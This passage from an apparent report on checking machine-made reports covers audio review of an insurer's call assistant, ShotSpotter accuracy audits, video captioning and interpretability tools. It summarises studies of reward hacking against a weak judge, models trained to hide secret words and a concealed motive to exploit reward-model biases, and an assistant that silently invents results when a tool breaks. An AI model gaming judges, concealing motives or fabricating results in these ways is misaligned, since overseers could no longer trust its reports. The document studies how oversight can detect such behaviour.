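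A critic can also learn to win without being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but only after the researchers limited the length of its objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time.

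### When the quotation is a sound clip

None of these experiments used sound. In the closest one, *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two models that could process an image debated a question about it before a text-only judge. The judge had only each debater's description of the image, with no verified quotations. On questions where the debaters disagreed, the strongest model was right 55.0% of the time by itself. The judge was right 59.9% of the time when that model was its only adviser and 60.5% after a debate. Debate helped the weaker models much more, but replacing quotations with descriptions seems to have removed most of the advantage that Khan and colleagues measured.

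Software can verify a quotation from a story by matching it exactly to the text. It can also confirm that a clip is an unaltered part of a recording, but this check doesn't establish what someone said in the clip or how they said it. If a debater quotes the transcript instead, an exact match proves only that the transcript contains those words, because the speech recognizer may have added words that nobody said.

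The argument can also distort what the listener hears. A debater who writes "the caller agrees at 3:05" is making the kind of suggestion that led listeners to hear phrases nobody had spoken. Showing the opposing claim as well adds a second suggestion without removing the first.

A debate over the cancellation call would therefore need a different order. Each side would first submit timestamps without comments. Software would play those passages from the original file, at the same volume and with some of the audio before and after, and the listener would write down what they contained. The listener would read the arguments only after that. Each side could also ask for a recording to compare, such as the assistant saying the same line to a calm caller. This should preserve some of the benefit of verified quotations, but someone would have to test it on calls with known answers.

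### Cost, privacy and rare events

This listening takes one reviewer about a week and a half. Playing 600 five-minute calls takes 50 hours, and 50 planted cases add about four. Playing all 100,000 calls would take more than 8,000 hours.

By the same formula, a larger budget is better spent on hearing more calls than on hearing the same calls twice. Two listeners who each catch 70% would together catch at most 91% if their errors were independent, so having both hear the same 600 calls gives n × s = 546. Giving each listener a different 600 calls gives 840, and therefore a lower ceiling. The insurer should save double listening for disputed calls and for confirming planted cases. Chaparala and colleagues found that summaries written by ear also need a second listener, but a reviewer who only has to answer "pressure or not" doesn't need to write a summary.

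Privacy is a harder problem because the checks require the insurer to keep recordings it might otherwise delete. Removing one speaker's voice only partly solves this. The software that Colonel and colleagues tested left 872 passages of patients' speech in the 48 recordings, and only five recordings had none. Privacy rules also restricted the researchers to models they could run on their own approved computers, so an overseer may not be able to use the most accurate judge.

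The insurer can reduce the intrusion by keeping a random sample of recordings instead of all of them, and by logging who plays each one. For some questions, reviewers could hear only the assistant, with a neutral tone marking when the caller was speaking. They could then judge haste and interruptions without hearing the caller's words, though they would also miss any crying. Callers should be free to refuse recording, and the insurer should state that its ceiling doesn't cover those who do.

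Random sampling is also poor at finding rare events. In the invented example from the start, the assistant pressed 20 callers in 10,000 and the judge missed five of them, so about one cleared call in 2,000 is bad. A random sample of 600 cleared calls would have only about a one-in-four chance of including a bad one. To lower the ceiling to one in 2,000, a listener who catches 70% of bad calls would have to hear about 8,600 calls and find no bad ones.

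The insurer should concentrate its search where harm is most likely. Suppose 2,000 of the cleared calls include crying, long silences or repeated overlaps. If reviewers check 600 of those at random and find nothing, the same 0.71% ceiling amounts to only about 14 calls. The insurer would still need a smaller random sample of the rest, because the software that picks out distressed callers also misses some. Complaints, such as the sister's, can lead reviewers to calls that no sample would have reached. But if a single bad call would be a disaster, sampling can't provide enough assurance, and the insurer has to prevent such calls, for example by passing bereaved callers to a person.

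### If software outperforms the listener

A stronger objection is that people shouldn't check software that is better than they are, and some evidence supports it. Software has already done better than people at recognizing fake voices and at comparing strangers' voices. In Chaparala and colleagues' study, a GPT-4o model that received the audio included 59% of the key facts in its summaries, while people's unedited summaries of the same recordings included 19%. A language model listed and counted those facts, which may have favored the machine-written summaries, but the gap is large.

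With tone, however, people were far more accurate than the machine judges that Jeon and colleagues tested on paired clips. Newer judges may close that gap, and they could eventually overtake people here too.

Even then, the checks would not require people to hear better. Whoever makes a planted case knows its correct answer, so a person who catches only 40% of planted cases can still establish that the judge catches 95%. The formula also accounts for a weak listener by raising the upper limit on the share of cleared calls that could be bad, so a clean sample would not give false comfort. If s fell to 10%, a clean sample of 600 would allow up to 5% of the cleared calls to be bad, and the insurer would know that it needed a better way to check them. It could check the sample with a second machine whose detection rate had been measured on planted cases that the first judge missed.

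People would still have to decide what counts as pressure, make the planted cases and keep them secret from the vendor. This becomes difficult if the software detects a kind of pressure that people can't recognize even after it points to the passage. The overseer could then test the software's predictions, such as whether the callers it flags are more likely to cancel a week later, but could no longer confirm individual results by listening.

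### What a report should disclose

Before relying on a report like "no pressure in 100,000 calls", an overseer should have at least this information:

- which calls the report covers, how many are missing, and where the original audio is
- which software produced the report, in which version and with what instructions, and whether it used the sound, a transcript or both
- anything else the software received, such as a complaint or another system's label
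- the miss and false-alarm rates for each kind of problem, with the number of test cases and how closely they resembled the real calls
- whether the verdict changed when only the delivery changed
- how many cleared calls people checked, how they chose them, and whether they had seen a transcript first
- how many planted cases those people caught, and the resulting upper bound
- what any second instrument shares with the first, and how many known cases both missed
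- the time of each cited passage, and who compared it with the recording
- who ran the tests, and whether they had a stake in the result

For the cancellation line, the central part could be short: "Two reviewers who had seen no transcripts listened to 600 randomly chosen calls and found no pressure. They caught 35 of 50 planted cases that the judge had missed. Up to about 0.7% of the cleared calls could still contain pressure, or 0.9% if we allow for the small number of planted cases." If neither the vendor nor the insurer can produce this information, the report may still help the insurer decide which calls to play first, but the insurer shouldn't use it to tell the caller's sister that nothing happened.

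## Signals other than speech

The checks on the cancellation line work because a reviewer can hear the assistant rushing, though not reliably, and the insurer can make test calls in which it knows the assistant rushed. For any other signal, an overseer can ask whether a person can perceive what the report describes and whether anyone can create test cases with known answers. The answers to these two questions differ greatly for gunshot alerts, long videos and the activity inside a language model.

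### Gunshot alerts

ShotSpotter is a gunshot detection service that SoundThinking sells to police forces. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) explains that wireless sensors around a city capture loud, sudden sounds and send them to a central service. Software there filters out sounds that are clearly not gunshots and works out where the rest came from. Staff then review each incident and alert the police if they think it was gunfire. SoundThinking marketed the whole process as taking less than 60 seconds, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), so the reviewers have little time to listen.

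ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a spokesperson who put the accuracy of ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system, at 97%. But an audit announced in the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) found that alerts identified confirmed shootings only 13% of the time. In the eight months the auditors examined, 80% to 92% of alerts were unconfirmed.

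Both figures can be correct, because they are based on different ways of counting alerts without evidence. Edgeworth Economics' *Shotspotter 2022 Accuracy Study* calculated an accuracy of 97.69% for 2019 to 2021 from the errors that police clients reported, so an alert that nobody complained about counted as correct. Clients reported that about 2,400 of some 672,000 alerts (0.36%) had involved no gunfire. The New York auditors counted 7,262 unconfirmed alerts in a single city in eight months. They counted an alert as a confirmed shooting only if police found supporting evidence, such as shell casings, a witness or a victim.

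An unconfirmed alert is hard to score because a firework may leave no more evidence than a shot fired into the air. The audit's figure combines two unknowns:

confirmed share = share of alerts that are real gunfire × chance that police find evidence of real gunfire

If police confirm 13% of alerts as gunfire, the true share is 26% if they find evidence after half of real shootings, and 78% if they find it after only one in six. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company objected that the audit used the wrong metrics, which is partly fair. The police department's reply, printed in the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of ShotSpotter Technology* (2024), said that the department was open to a better standard but that the auditors had not recommended one.

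The company's own metric is no better, because even a diligent police force can't report a false alarm if it finds nothing at the scene and doesn't know what made the noise. Edgeworth defends the metric by noting that accuracy looked about the same whether clients reported many possible errors or few, but that comparison doesn't account for errors that clients can't identify.

Missed shots are an even bigger problem for this metric. Edgeworth cites a Brookings estimate that 88% of gunfire goes unreported to police. If that is right, and people report missed shots about as often as others, police learn of only 12% of the shots the system misses, and client reports would understate the misses about eightfold. The estimate may be too high, though, because Brookings used ShotSpotter data, and any fireworks among the alerts would have counted as unreported gunfire.

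Staff can hear the sound, but the alert is about what caused it, whereas the haste in the cancellation call is in the recording itself. Test cases with known answers are easier to get, because police could fire guns into a bullet trap and set off fireworks at recorded times without warning the review staff. This would test the sensors, software and staff together, whereas playing old recordings to the staff would test only the staff.

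If gunshots are rare, even a gunshot detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. A city using one would therefore also need to know how often other loud noises occur.

A false alarm can send officers to a place where nobody has committed a crime. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* notes critics' concern that such responses lead to over-policing in minority neighborhoods. Cities still disagree about the service. Cape Town stopped using it in mid-2026, while Detroit's council voted five to four to renew its contract, as reported in WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026).

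### Long video

People can't watch thousands of hours of video in full, though they can check any given moment. Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines, films its ten-hour shifts and has a model describe each one. If the model writes that the robot stopped for a patient at 3:14, a reviewer can check this in seconds.

Video is easier to skim than speech, because a reviewer can look through still images. One image every ten seconds turns a ten-hour shift into 3,600 images. But an event that lasts two seconds has a one-in-five chance of appearing in one of them, and a still image doesn't show how fast a robot was moving.

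*VidOmni-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can verify video descriptions sentence by sentence. It uses a measure called certificate length, which is the shortest stretch of video someone needs to complete a task. Checking "the robot stopped for a patient at 3:14" might require five seconds of video, but checking "the robot never touched anyone" requires the whole shift. Measuring certificate length takes so much work that the researchers did it for only 30 videos per benchmark.

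Planted cases work well for video. *NOAH* (2025) inserts an extra event into a video, asks models to describe the result, and counts the events that each description invents or omits. The test targets a model's tendency to tell a coherent story, which can lead it to drop an event that doesn't fit or add one that would. The hospital could insert a clip of a near collision into an ordinary shift, though a visible change in lighting might reveal that the clip was added.

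Researchers can also have people mark the mistakes in existing descriptions. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) introduces 1,167 pairs of videos and descriptions in which annotators marked the false passages. A model trained on this task was much better at finding such passages than a model without that training.

Scoring a description against a written reference is less reliable because, as *Omni-Captioner* (2025) acknowledges, a model may mention a detail that is in the recording but missing from the reference. A scorer who treats every detail missing from the reference as invented makes the same mistake as someone who treats every unconfirmed gunshot alert as false, although with video someone can go back and check the recording.

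Models still make simple visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

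The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when prompts were scored in groups of four related ones and a model had to get the whole group right on every repeated try. The prompts contained text and still images, so the results don't directly measure how well models describe video. But small error rates add up in a long description. If a model gets each simple observation right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a description with 50 observations has about a 36% chance of having no mistakes.

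### Putting a model's internal activity into words

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at each layer. Activations can contain information that the model never writes, such as a sign that it is treating a task as a test. Overseers would want this information, but people can't interpret the numbers by looking at them.

Researchers have trained language models to describe activations. One kind, an activation oracle, answers questions about them. To build one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) started with a copy of the model they wanted to examine. They added activations to the copy's internal calculations at placeholder positions in a prompt, asked a question, and trained the copy to give the known answer. The training set of about a million examples included questions about the instructions a model had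 received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after a passage.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can learn from activations without known answers. It consists of two models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measured how close they were with this formula:

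fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs the team trained at Anthropic scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Before this training, the team trained both models on text summaries so that the descriptions would start out as readable English, but the reward does not require the descriptions to be true.

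### Secrets with known answers

Researchers can train a model to keep a secret so that they have a known answer to test against. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. For hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. A method that used only the model's text outperformed the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret they tested.

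Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could help uncover a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on invented documents describing a fictional Oxford paper about 52 biases in the software that scores models during training. Its trainers then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal what it was doing. An AI auditor that could question the model and read NLA descriptions could identify this motive without access to the training data. The NLA did not help the auditor find significantly more of the odd behaviors.

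This is a strong result for an investigation, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under examination, so it started with that model's knowledge of the fictional paper. Some of what it wrote may have come from that knowledge instead of the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, but it should matter to someone who wants to know what influenced a particular answer. The insurer shouldn't rely on a transcript written by its own assistant for much the same reason.

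Planted secrets may also be easier to read than motives that develop during ordinary training. General conversation made up 90% of the secret-word models' training data to reduce this problem, but the test still can't measure how well an oracle would find a secret that nobody planted.

### Right theme, wrong detail

An overseer can check some parts of an NLA description against the text the model received. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about that text. Themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the subject but named a source the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring words were more likely to be true.

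Reconstruction is a weak test of a description's details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed one specific claim at a time in an NLA's descriptions and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It clearly did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, although the original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This method can miss real effects, so 2% is a minimum, but most of the score evidently came from the general subject of the descriptions.

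Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar gap. The reconstructor ranked descriptions of the right activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but above fluent versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 cases the 95% range is about 47% to 73%, so the second result is compatible with guessing. The reconstructor also had access to the real activation, an advantage no human reader has.

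*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still include a false statement about what the activation does. The false statement doesn't make the reconstruction worse if the reconstructor doesn't use it.

In the worst case, the reconstructor uses the false statement. Dingeto found that pairs of small models trained on artificial stories developed private codes, in which false wording carried information the reconstructor had learned to use. Neither Denamganaï nor Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found much sign of this in larger NLAs, so such codes are more a possibility to test for than an established fault.

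Better training may reduce the false claims, but it can't easily correct those about the model's inner state, which matter most. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used another model as a judge to reward accurate claims and penalize false ones. A short period of this training made checkable claims more accurate, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague. Claims about the model's inner state earned no reward or penalty because the judge couldn't check them. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) slowed the growth of invented claims with a richer training signal. This is promising, but it also doesn't show whether a claim about the inner state is true.

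Activation oracles have related problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### What the descriptions add to the transcript

A description of a model's activations is worth producing only if it gives an overseer information that the model's input and output don't. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with the open model Qwen3-8B. Qwen was usually better at inferring a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book, with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better with the text alone than Qwen did with either. An overseer with access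 to a strong model might therefore learn more by giving it the transcript.

In a test of silent fabrication, the researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of those moments contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts raised a false alarm. The results varied too much between training runs to rank different NLAs, but some descriptions gave evidence of fabrication that a transcript may not contain.

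The descriptions helped less in explaining why a model had made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong answer as if it were correct, then used the descriptions to predict whether the mark had caused Qwen's error. The predictions stopped improving early in training. They also cite a study in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

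An NLA can also miss something written in the model's own output. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no mention of this even in descriptions of activations right next to those words. They sampled 50 positions per response, partly because each description takes about 500 tokens (pieces of words) to write. Describing every position becomes impractical for text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

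### Which signals people can check

| Signal | Human access | Source of known answers | Main way the report fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshot alerts | People can hear the bang but may not know what made it | Test shots and fireworks at recorded times | It labels another loud noise as gunfire, and no evidence remains to correct it |
| Long video | People can watch any moment, but not all of them | Inserted events, and descriptions with marked mistakes | It invents an event or leaves one out |
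| A model's activations | People can't perceive their meaning at all | Secrets and motives trained into a model | It gets the theme right and the details wrong, or omits something important |

People can check video more directly than other signals. If a description gives a time, a reviewer can watch that moment and usually tell whether the description is right. Checking a claim that something never happened still requires a random sample and a measured detection rate, as on the cancellation line.

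A person reviewing a gunshot alert can check whether the recording sounds like gunfire, but only evidence from outside the recording can establish that someone fired a gun. A city that uses these alerts should therefore test the whole system with sounds whose source is known, and report unconfirmed alerts separately instead of counting them as right or wrong.

People can check what a description of activations states about the text, but not what it states about the model's internal state, so for that an overseer has to rely on tests of the instrument. Reading a random sample of descriptions would not reveal the misses, because readers would have nothing to compare the descriptions with. The oracle's success rate with secret words was 21%. At that rate, finding no secret would be very weak evidence that there was none. Even if the oracle never raised a false alarm, this result would lower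 a 50% chance of a secret only to about 44%.

People can test some claims about a model's internal activity by observing its behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, an NLA description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, but it tested the claim about the plan by changing the model's output, much as counterfactual pairs test a speech judge.

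Such tests require access to the model's internals, which the insurer lacks because it rents its assistant. An overseer with that access can use the descriptions as leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and its NLA descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data was faulty and searched it. They found questions that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language, a mismatch anyone could confirm by reading the examples.
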